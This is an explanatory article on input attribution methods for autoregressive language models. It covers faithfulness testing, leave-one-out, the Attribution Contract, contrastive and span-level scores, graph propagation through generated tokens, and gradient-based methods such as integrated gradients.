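# Input saliency attributions for autoregressive language models, and how they are tested against what the model does

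## What an input attribution is and what would make it correct

An input attribution is a set of scores, one for each token in a language model's context, meant to show how much each token contributed to something the model produced. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model takes in and produces text. Researchers also call these scores saliency, and they usually display them as a heatmap that shades the prompt's higher-scoring tokens darker. A heatmap is easy to produce, but establishing that it matches what drove the model's output is much harder and requires some knowledge of how the model produces that output.

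### From a prompt to the next token

An autoregressive language model produces text one token at a time and predicts each token from all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product of such predictions:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = P(t_1)\,P(t_2 \mid t_1) \cdots P(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

Autoregressive language models are usually decoder-only transformers, as in the GPT and Llama families. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a series of additions to a running vector at each position in the text.

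A language model given the prompt "Maria left her umbrella in Oslo, so on Monday she flew back to" splits it into tokens and looks up each token's embedding in a learned table. The embedding is the vector of numbers that stands for the token at the model's input. Each position then carries its own vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it.

A layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions. It has several heads, and in each head, position $i$ receives a weighted sum of the vectors at its own and earlier positions:

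$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that determines what passes from one position to another. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. The model computes them for each text by comparing the vectors at $i$ and $j$. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both blocks add their results to the residual stream.

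After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives the probabilities from which the model draws the next token. If it draws "Oslo", that token is added to the end of the text and the procedure repeats, so the tokens a model generates become input to its later predictions.

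The condition $j \le i$ in the formula is the causal mask, which prevents each position from receiving anything from the text that follows it. Two prompts with the same opening therefore have identical internal vectors throughout that opening, and removing a token can change the computation only at the positions after it. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses this when removing pieces of a context one at a time. It stores the attention inputs for the unchanged opening and reuses them, which saves about half the arithmetic.

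Within those limits, attention mixes information from different tokens thoroughly. After a few layers, the vector at "Monday" may carry information about the umbrella and Oslo, so it no longer represents just the token at its position. This mixing is the main reason input attribution needs methods at all.

### Scores over the context

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define an input attribution as a function that takes a model, an input of $N$ tokens and an output, and returns a vector $(\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N)$ of real numbers. A single number $f(\mathbf{x})$, the target score, represents the output, such as the logit of one token. The analyst has to choose the target score and decide which tokens can receive credit. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that the attribution scores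 have no fixed meaning until both choices are explicit.

Suppose the target score is the logit of "Oslo" after the prompt about Maria. An attribution might assign 7.5 to "Oslo", 1.8 to "back", 0.9 to "flew", 0.1 to "umbrella" and −0.3 to "Monday". (These numbers are invented.) The negative score means "Monday" slightly lowered the logit.

The methods for computing such numbers fall into a few families:

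- Gradient methods calculate how steeply the target score changes as each token's embedding moves a little.
- Removal methods take a token out, or put something else in its place, and run the model again.
- Attention methods build scores from the weights $a_{ij}$.
- Backward relevance methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, start with the output score and share it out layer by layer until it rests on the input tokens.

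Bastings and Filippova (2020) object to using attention weights as input attributions, even though the model already computes one per token. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, they argue that each weight describes one point in the computation, where the vectors may already contain information from other tokens. The other families of methods try to account for the whole path from embedding to output.

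### Who wants the scores, and what they leave out

Nguyen describes three people who could use input attributions. A practitioner finds an invented fact in a summary and needs to know whether it came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words. A safety researcher has a harmful output and wants to find the part of the input that triggered it. A scientist studying in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, wants to know which features of the prompt the model uses. Attributions also have a security use. *AttnTrace* (2025) presents a method for tracing a bad output back to the responsible texts in a long context, such as instructions that an attacker planted.

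Contexts have grown longer as models have come to work as agents, calling tools and acting over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline's support agent that tells a customer "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The agent based this claim on its earlier judgement that the customer was eligible, which it had reached by combining the customer's stated health reason with an insurance field in a retrieved record. A single attribution pass over the conversation gave the highest score to the message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. *Tokengeist* recovers the chain by repeating the attribution at each of the agent's earlier turns. The single pass can correctly identify what the model drew on directly in its last turn without helping someone check the refund claim.

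Even a perfect set of scores would not explain how the model gets from input to output. According to Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page from an interpretability research group, attribution identifies what the model used, but finding out how the model processed it takes other tools, such as the analysis of circuits (groups of internal components that carry out a task together). A high score on "Oslo" is equally consistent with a model that merely repeats the last city in the text and one that works out where the umbrella is. Bastings and Filippova, who defend saliency methods, accept that a collection of per-token scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

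### Faithful or merely convincing

Different attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction, so users need a reason to trust one over another. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. A heatmap can look right without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, cite studies of reoffending predictions, credit and college admission in which an unfaithful explanation could hide a model's reliance on race or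 gender from its users.

A sensible-looking heatmap is weak evidence that an attribution is correct, because the reader already knows what a sensible answer would be. Anyone who reads the prompt about Maria expects "Oslo" to be highlighted, and a program that highlighted every proper noun would meet that expectation without using the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared saliency maps for images with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without any trained model, and found some of them strikingly similar. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which attribution and other interpretability methods returned plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

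Showing that people perform better with explanations also doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve even though the highlighted tokens were chosen at random. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject comparison with human-marked answers as a test of faithfulness, because people mark the words a model ought to use, which may differ from the words it does use. If a model relies on a stray comma, the heatmap should highlight that comma, because the developer needs to know about it.

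*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested whether the two properties are linked in language models. It measured how much the top-scored tokens overlapped with the words that annotators had marked as justifying the label of each sentence pair in a dataset. Across three models, this overlap had almost no correlation with the paper's measure of faithfulness (below 0.04 in absolute value). With about 400 examples per model, the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.14 or more, so a weak link remains possible, but it would be too weak for anyone to judge faithfulness by eye.

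Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend judging how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which kinds of input, rather than calling it simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation shorter than the model's full computation loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find inputs on which it fails.

### Interventions and leave-one-out

What makes measurement possible is that a heatmap amounts to a claim about which tokens matter more than others, and an experimenter can check such a claim by changing the tokens. An intervention is a deliberate change to the input or the inside of a model, made to see how the output changes. The simplest one on the input removes a single token. The resulting change in the target score is that token's leave-one-out score, or LOO:

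$$\text{LOO}_i = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$. If the logit of "Oslo" is 14.0 with the full prompt and 6.5 once the earlier "Oslo" is gone, that token's score is 7.5. The same formula serves for longer stretches of text. Liu and colleagues take the log-probability of a whole response as the target and remove sentences or paragraphs. *ContextCite* (2024) sets up the task for either an entire response or a single statement within it.

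Leave-one-out is attractive as a reference because it requires no theory of how the network works internally. Its scores are in the units of the output, and anyone who can run the model can repeat the measurement. But it needs one run for the full input and another for each removed piece, so removing one token at a time from a 1,000-token context takes 1,001 runs. Much research therefore looks for approximations that need less compute. Liu and colleagues judge their approximations by how well these recover the few passages with exceptionally large leave-one-out scores, and Bau Lab calls removal "ground truth" in a comparison of methods.

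A leave-one-out score is correct by construction only about the effect of removing one token alone, in one particular way. It may not predict the effect of removing two tokens together. If the prompt had mentioned Oslo twice, either mention might have been enough for the model, and both could have scored near zero even though the prediction depended on the city. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports this problem in practice. Intervening on one token or one step of a model's written reasoning often had no measurable effect, so the experiments removed groups of steps.

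### What "without" means

The notation $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ also doesn't specify how feature $i$ is removed. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, finds that each depends on how it removes a feature, which model behaviour it analyses and how it summarises the feature's influence. Removing a feature is awkward in text. Deleting "Oslo" shifts every later token one position earlier and leaves the fragment "her umbrella in, so on Monday". Setting its embedding to zeros keeps the length but gives the model a vector that corresponds to no word. Replacing it with "Bergen" keeps the sentence natural, but the score then measures the effect of "Oslo" relative to "Bergen".

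Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, argue that zeroing a token is misleading because the altered sentence is unlike the data the model learned from (out of distribution). They propose averaging over the possible replacements for the token instead.

How a test removes words can reverse its conclusion. Basu and Chakraborty give the example of the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", for which an attention-based attribution picked out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Their test keeps the chosen words, removes the rest, and measures how much of the model's score for "positive" remains, on a scale where an empty review counts as zero. 79% of the score remained when they deleted the other words, but only 39% when they replaced them with words from other reviews. They also compared the chosen words with random sets of the same size.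 For one Llama 3.2 model on the sentence-pair task, the attention-chosen tokens beat random ones 86.4% of the time under deletion but 42.6% under replacement, where chance is 50%.

Other comparisons depend less on the choice of substitute. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reran its benchmark with padding tokens instead of zeroed embeddings, and its method kept its ranking against the alternatives on Llama and Qwen models. Both substitutes preserve the length of the text and carry no content, so this was a smaller change than the one Basu and Chakraborty made.

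Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness by two conditions. The scores must predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in that way. Many common forms of removal would fail the second condition, because training on ordinary text doesn't teach an autoregressive model any signal for "nothing here". Madsen and colleagues conclude that developers should train models with tokens masked out, as they did with their own. Basu and Chakraborty prefer to leave the model as deployed and repeat the test with more than one kind of removal, treating any gap between the results as a measure of uncertainty. Someone auditing a model already in use can only take the second approach, and any claim that an attribution is correct then has to specify the kind of removal used to test it.

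## Choosing what is explained and which tokens can be credited

The analyst has to specify both the question and the kind of removal before anyone can judge whether an attribution is right. An autoregressive model's input includes its own earlier output, so someone who asks which tokens mattered for the tenth word of an answer may mean tokens in the prompt, the nine words before it, or both. They may also be more interested in explaining the whole answer than that one word. The same attribution method, applied to the same model and text, can give a different heatmap for each of these questions.

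### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen proposes that analysts write the question down as five choices, which together make up an "Attribution Contract":

- The score is the target score, such as a logit or a log-probability.
- The conditioning is whatever the analyst holds fixed. A fixed token stays in the model's input at its real value, but the method never alters it, so it receives no credit.
- The output is what the analyst wants to explain: one token, a span of text or an entire response.
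- The process is the way the model generates text. Autoregressive models write from left to right, while diffusion language models refine a whole sequence over many steps, so an analyst can also ask which step settled on a particular word.
- The eligible features are the parts of the input that can receive credit.

Nguyen's example is a model that receives the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and answers "Le chien est noir." Call the prompt $x$ and the generated tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The generated prefix $y_{<t}$ consists of the tokens the model has written before $y_t$. At least three contracts fit this case:

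| Setting | Score | Can receive credit | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | prompt and generated prefix | nothing |
| Prompt-conditioned | $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | prompt | generated prefix |
| Span-level | $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, added up over every token in the span | prompt | the whole generated span |

In the local next-token setting with "noir" as the output, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which is reasonable because those words make a French adjective likely to come next. In the prompt-conditioned setting, this prefix still helps the model predict "noir" but can't receive credit, and most of the credit goes to "black". The span-level setting explains all four French words together, so "dog" can receive credit through "chien" and "black" through "noir".

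Prompt-conditioned scores account only for what the prompt adds given the prefix. If "Le chien est" already made "noir" fairly likely, there would be little to credit to the prompt tokens, but a heatmap that gives the top token its darkest shade would look just as dark.

### How much credit goes to the model's own words

To measure how much these choices matter, Nguyen ran OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, on 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset. The answers were at most 16 tokens. Nguyen explained each generated token's logit with integrated gradients (IG), which averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

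In the local next-token setting, the generated prefix received an average of 29% of the attribution, measured by absolute value. The question received 25%, and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, received 10%. The remaining 36% went to chat-template tokens, which mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Much of that share fell on the marker at the start of the text, which receives a lot of the model's attention although it carries no content.

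Nguyen then held the generated prefix fixed and attributed the same predictions to the prompt alone. This removed the prefix's share and also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.63, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, and their top-five lists overlapped by 56% on average.

These figures come from one method, one model and short answers. Some of the reordering could be estimation error, because IG is numerically unreliable on mixture-of-experts models like OLMoE, which send each token through a few selected sub-networks. The prefix's share would probably be larger in longer responses, since *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) found that early generated tokens depend mostly on the prompt and later ones increasingly on what the model has already written.

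Using a local next-token map to answer a question about the prompt is what Nguyen calls the "self-attribution fallacy." A practitioner who finds an invented fact in a summary, for example, might run an attribution on the invented word with both the document and the unfinished summary eligible, and see most of the credit fall on the summary's preceding words. Those words would score highly for almost any word in a fluent sentence, because they determine what can grammatically follow, so the map doesn't show that the model's own text caused the error or that the document played no part. To find out whether a passage in the document prompted the invention, the practitioner has to hold the summary so far fixed and make only the document eligible. The choice of map also affects the repair, since the first suggests changing how the model generates text and the second suggests changing a passage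 in the source.

The local map is informative about the token it explains. When Nguyen removed tokens in the order given by such maps, with the prefix included, this order outperformed random orderings for 91% of the explained tokens.

### Logit, log-probability or probability

Explaining a token's logit, log-probability or probability can give different rankings of the prompt tokens, even though all three scores put the possible next tokens in the same order for any one input. When Nguyen changed only the score, the rankings of prompt tokens correlated at 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability.

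The gradients show why. Let $z_v$ be the logit of vocabulary token $v$, $p_v$ its probability and $y$ the token to be explained. With $\nabla$ standing for the gradient with respect to one input token's embedding,

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_y = p_y \, \nabla \log p_y$$

When the log-probability is explained, an input token's score is its effect on the explained word's logit minus its average effect on the logits of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. If "est" raises the logits of "noir", "blanc" and every other plausible adjective by the same amount, it gets a high score for the logit of "noir" but almost none for the log-probability, because it does little to make "noir" more likely relative to the others.

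The second equation only multiplies by $p_y$, which is the same for every input token. *Jacobian Scopes* notes, in a similar case, that a shared factor doesn't change a gradient ranking. A method that uses only the gradient at the real input would therefore rank the tokens identically for probability and log-probability. But IG combines gradients from many points along its path, and $p_y$ differs from point to point, so the probability version gives more weight to the parts of the path where $p_y$ is high.

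Multiplying each contribution by $p_y$ before averaging can reverse the order of two tokens, even on a path with only two points. In an invented example, token A contributes 6 to the log-probability and token B contributes 1 at the first point, where $p_y$ is 0.01. At the second point, where $p_y$ is 0.5, A contributes 1 and B contributes 2. The plain averages are 3.5 for A and 1.5 for B, so A ranks first. With the multiplication, they are 0.28 for A and about 0.51 for B, so B ranks first.

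Leave-one-out scores don't have this problem. Each compares the full input with one altered input, and the altered input that lowers the log-probability most also lowers the probability most. The logit can still rank the tokens differently, since removing a token may also change the competing logits.

Attributions can explain other targets when no single next token is of special interest. *Jacobian Scopes* uses one gradient method with three targets: the logit of a chosen token, the shape of the whole predicted distribution, and the model's confidence. In one example, a Llama model could translate a line of Dante in many ways, so it spread its predicted probabilities over several openings. The distribution target traces that whole spread back to the Italian phrase, whereas a heatmap for one opening would explain an arbitrary pick.

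### Why this token and not that one

Predicting a word such as "barking" involves several choices, including part of speech, verb form and meaning. Yin and Neubig (2022) argue in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that a single heatmap mixes the evidence for all of them. For the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", common methods usually gave the highest score to the last word, "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next, but not why the verb is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

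Their remedy is to choose a second token, the foil, and explain the gap between the two:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = z_{\text{target}}(\mathbf{x}) - z_{\text{foil}}(\mathbf{x})$$

Any attribution method can use this gap as its target score. For methods that remove tokens, a token's contrastive score is how much its removal shrinks the gap. If removing "from" lowered the logits of "barking" and "crying" by 5 each, its ordinary score would be 5 and its contrastive score 0. If removing "dog" lowered the logit of "barking" by 3 and did not change that of "crying", both scores would be 3. In Yin and Neubig's example from GPT-2, "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favoured "barking" over "walking".

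The contrast also removes the previous section's choice between logits and log-probabilities. The two differ only by a term that all candidates share, which the subtraction cancels, so the gap between two candidates is the same in either. But the analyst has to pick a foil, and the choice of foil changes what is being explained.

Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive scores from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo matched such words better overall than ordinary scores did, and the ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. The improvement tended to be larger when the decisive word was further from the prediction. This is evidence that contrastive scores highlight the words a grammarian would, which is closer to plausibility than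 to faithfulness, since a model could predict the right pronoun for some other reason.

They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. Accuracy was 61.4% with no explanation. With a gradient method, it was 64.0% for ordinary scores and 65.6% for contrastive scores. With a removal method, it was 63.1% for ordinary scores and 64.6% for contrastive scores. These gains are small, and the models are now old.

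The contrast is still used. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) subtracts each prompt token's score for an incorrect option from its score for the correct one, on puzzles where the model must follow a chain of facts. When the model solved a puzzle, the positive scores were concentrated on the facts in the correct chain much more than chance would predict.

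### Single tokens, spans and whole responses

Users often want an explanation for a sentence or a full answer. By default, Captum, an open-source explanation library, explains the log-probability of the whole output sequence, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes this default and how users can choose a different target, such as the uncertainty of the next-token distribution. Users can also define the features that can be credited. For example, they may treat "Palm Coast" as one feature because changing "Palm" alone would name a city that doesn't exist.

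Summing attributions over output tokens can hide effects that cancel out. Miglani and colleagues gave a model a prompt about Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, that broke off just before naming his hobbies, and attributed the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The city scored 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These add up to −0.07, so a single score for all three hobbies would make the city look almost irrelevant, although it affected golfing more than any other feature did. The occupation scored lower for golfing, at 0.76, but its three scores add up to 0.59. Anyone who explains a long output with one number per input token should therefore check whether the token's effects on different parts of the output have opposite signs.

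The choice of which span to explain matters more for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intermediate tokens receive much of the attribution, leaving little for the prompt. One way around this is to explain the reasoning and the answer together and let only prompt tokens receive credit. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does this by scoring each prompt token according to its effect on the probability of the whole response.

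Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, make the span-level question precise. They store the response and mask the chosen prompt tokens all at once, using the model's end-of-sequence token as the mask. Then they compare the two values of

$$F(x; y) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of positions in the response that the analyst wants to explain. Their method divides the difference among the masked tokens, with positive scores for tokens that supported the response and negative scores for those that opposed it. The scores add up to the measured difference, so a user can total them by sentence or passage.

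Even when the response's words are held fixed in this way, the model's internal vectors at those positions change, because attention brings them information from the altered prompt. If the original prompt led the model to encode something at "chien" that the word doesn't show, masking the prompt removes that too.

### Influence that passes through generated tokens

A common way to attribute a model's output to its prompt is to score each output token against all the earlier ones, discard the scores that fall on generated tokens, and add up the rest. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) criticises this procedure for leaving out the prompt's indirect influence through generated tokens. If a model solving a maths problem uses a number from the prompt to write an intermediate result, and then bases its answer on that result, an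 attribution for the answer that keeps only the direct scores on the prompt will give the number too little credit.

Their framework, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), keeps the scores on generated tokens and uses them to pass credit further back. It can start from any existing attribution method. For each generated token, it sets negative scores to zero and divides the others by their total so that they add up to one. This gives a matrix $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s credit that goes to the earlier token $j$. CAGE then multiplies the shares along every route back through the text and adds the routes together:

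$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The first term covers direct influence, the second covers influence through one intermediate token, and so on. The series is finite because credit can only pass to earlier tokens.

Suppose 10% of an answer's credit goes to the prompt's first sentence, 30% to the second and 60% to an intermediate step, and that 80% of the step's own credit goes to the first sentence and 20% to the second. (These numbers are also invented.) The second sentence has the higher direct score, 0.3 to 0.1. CAGE reverses the order, giving the first sentence 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and the second 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.

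Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, using three sets of tasks: listing facts from the prompt, solving maths problems and answering questions that combine several facts. They blanked out prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than the direct-only version of the same method in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 16% on the maths problems and 11% on the other tasks. Some margins were very small, such as a score of 0.184 against 0.185 (lower is better).

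The paper's abstract reports average faithfulness gains of up to 40%, but that figure is for a different measure, attribution coverage, on the maths problems. Coverage is the share of relevant sentences that receive roughly equal credit. An even spread of credit scores well whether or not the model relied on the sentences evenly, so coverage is a weaker test of faithfulness than the deletion tests.

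Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction and don't claim that it mirrors the model's internal computation. Because CAGE sets negative scores to zero, it can't show that a token worked against the answer. It also divides scores by their total, which hides the size of the effect, since a generated token that barely depended on earlier tokens still passes on a full share of credit. In a test on 100 examples, though, dropping both constraints made the results worse. With removal as the base method, the deletion score worsened from 0.186 to 0.214, because values grew out of control or changed sign as they passed through the graph.

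Multiplying shares also assumes that a prompt token's share of the credit for an intermediate step holds for whichever part of that step the answer depends on. An answer may depend only on the number in the sentence "So Tom has 12 apples", even though much of the credit for that sentence went to the prompt's mentions of Tom and apples. Finer units reduce this problem but require more computation. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that take images as well as text, following a matrix of token-to-token contributions forward through the reasoning.

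### Testing the question that the analyst asked

Under the testing rule Nguyen derives from the contract, an experimenter changes only the eligible tokens, keeps fixed whatever the contract holds fixed, and measures the effect on the score the contract specifies. To test a prompt-conditioned attribution for "noir", for example, the experimenter removes "black" from the prompt, leaves "Le chien est" in place, and measures how far the log-probability of "noir" falls. Removing "chien" would not test this attribution, because it gives "chien" no score.

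When the output is a span or a full response, the experimenter should score the original output again under the altered prompt. Generating a new response would test something different. Without the word "black", the model might write a sentence of a different length with no adjective, so there would be no "noir" whose probability could be compared. Random sampling would also add differences unrelated to the removed word.

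In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) distinguish resampling, which measures how a change affects the range of reasoning a model might produce, from their method, AttriCoT, which estimates what made each step of one particular trace likely. AttriCoT removes one sentence or step at a time from the prompt and the trace, then scores the remaining text again. Because the model computes probabilities for all positions in one pass, a single altered run gives the effect on every later step and takes much less compute than generating new reasoning. The two methods can give different results for the same step. If someone deletes a fact that the model could easily work out again, new reasoning may recover it and reach the same answer, while the stored text after the gap becomes less probable.

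Even with re-scoring, the result depends on which span is scored. Suppose the stored reasoning contains "the total is 12" and the experimenter deletes the original quantities from the prompt. The final "12" may remain almost certain, because the model can copy it from the reasoning. The quantities would then seem unimportant if only the answer were scored, although scoring the reasoning as well would show a drop in probability at the step where the model added them up. A test that keeps the reasoning in place and scores only the answer can therefore miss the kind of influence that CAGE traces.

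Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on Qwen3-8B by masking high-scoring prompt tokens in steps and re-scoring the full stored response. DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks. On the other three, which ask for several items hidden in a long text, FlashTrace, by Pan and colleagues, scored best. It traces credit back through the reasoning in repeated steps. The test used the same target score and masking token as DeltaTrace, so the result is good evidence that DeltaTrace works well for that target and that kind of masking, but weaker evidence against methods designed to explain a single token or to use another kind of removal.

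## Scores computed from gradients

Once an analyst has chosen a target score and the tokens that can receive credit for it, the least computationally demanding way to score those tokens is usually to differentiate the target score. Software for training neural networks already computes derivatives by backpropagation, which starts at the output and applies the chain rule to each operation in turn. For attribution, backpropagation continues to the input embeddings. It can't go further, as Miglani and colleagues point out, because looking up a token's embedding in a table isn't differentiable.

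The gradient for token $i$ is a vector, $\mathbf{g}_i = \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f(\mathbf{x})$, with one number for each dimension of the embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$. If the embedding moves by a small amount $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the target score changes by about $\mathbf{g}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}$. A heatmap shows one number per token, so an attribution method has to reduce this vector, which often has thousands of entries, to a single score.

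### From a vector to one number

Suppose a token has the two-dimensional embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (3, −4). The three usual reductions give it different scores:

| Score | Formula | Value | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the gradient | $\sum_k \lvert g_{ik} \rvert$ | 7 | direction and sign |
| L2 norm of the gradient | $\sqrt{\sum_k g_{ik}^2}$ | 5 | direction and sign |
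| Gradient × input (dot product) | $\mathbf{g}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}_i$ | 2 | the size of parts that cancel |

The L2 norm of the gradient is the largest change in the target score, per unit of distance, that a tiny movement of the embedding can cause. The L1 norm is the largest change, per unit of movement in each dimension, when every dimension can move independently by up to the same small amount. The two norms can rank tokens differently. For example, a token with the gradient (3, 4) scores 7 by L1 and 5 by L2, while a token with the gradient (0, 6) scores 6 by both.

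The norm of a token's gradient can't show whether the token supported or opposed the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) leaves maps of absolute gradients out of its comparison for this reason. The sign is hard to recover because the gradient has a separate sign in every dimension, and no single direction corresponds to "more of this token".

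The dot product has a sign, but contributions from different dimensions can cancel. In the example, contributions of 6 and −4 leave only 2, so a token with large opposing effects can look unimportant. For its gradient × input baseline, *Jacobian Scopes* multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and takes the L2 norm of the result. This gives about 7.2 in the example and avoids the cancellation, but it loses the sign again. Two papers that report "gradient × input" may therefore be using different scores.

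### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient norm measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a token's embedding moved slightly. A token's contribution is how much it changes the output relative to a reference input. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The output is far more sensitive to the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second (invented amounts), the first would contribute 105,000 and the second 10,000, relative to investing nothing.

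*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing the two kinds of score separately, since they capture different things. To get from a sensitivity to an estimated contribution, one multiplies the gradient by the distance between the input and the reference. Gradient × input does this with a reference of zero:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x} \text{ with } \mathbf{x}_i = 0) \approx \mathbf{g}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}_i$$

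Gradient × input takes little compute and estimates the leave-one-out score for removing a token by setting its embedding to zero. The estimate is exact when the model is linear. Otherwise, as Ancona and colleagues show, the exact score uses the average gradient as the token's embedding grows from zero to its real value, with all other tokens unchanged. Gradient × input uses only the gradient at the real value, which may be very different from the average.

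### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how badly this can go wrong with a function of one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$$

The output of a function with one input, $x$, rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient norm and gradient × input are both 0, even though changing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

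*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes saturation as small gradients around an input on which the network depends heavily. In a language model, the choice of target score can cause it. The gradient of a log-probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1, so if a prompt makes the model almost certain of "Oslo", every token in the prompt can get a tiny score. The logit of "Oslo" has no upper limit, so its gradient doesn't have to shrink as the model becomes more certain.

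### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $\mathbf{x}'$ to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f\big(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an IG score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

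IG can also divide credit between redundant tokens that leave-one-out can miss, such as two mentions of Oslo. For $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs at 1, the gradients and leave-one-out scores are all 0, but IG with a baseline of zero gives each input 0.5.

In all these cases the IG scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the real input. This property is called completeness:

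$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}')$$

The completeness of integrated gradients (IG) follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up slope times distance along a path gives the total change. The theorem applies only if the target score has no jumps, and expert routing in mixture-of-experts models can cause them. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness makes the size and sign of the scores meaningful. If the logit of "Oslo" is 14 for the prompt and 4 at the baseline, a token with a score of 3 accounts for 3 units of the 10-unit difference. Reducing each token's IG vector to a norm destroys completeness, because negative contributions become positive and the scores no longer add up to the difference.

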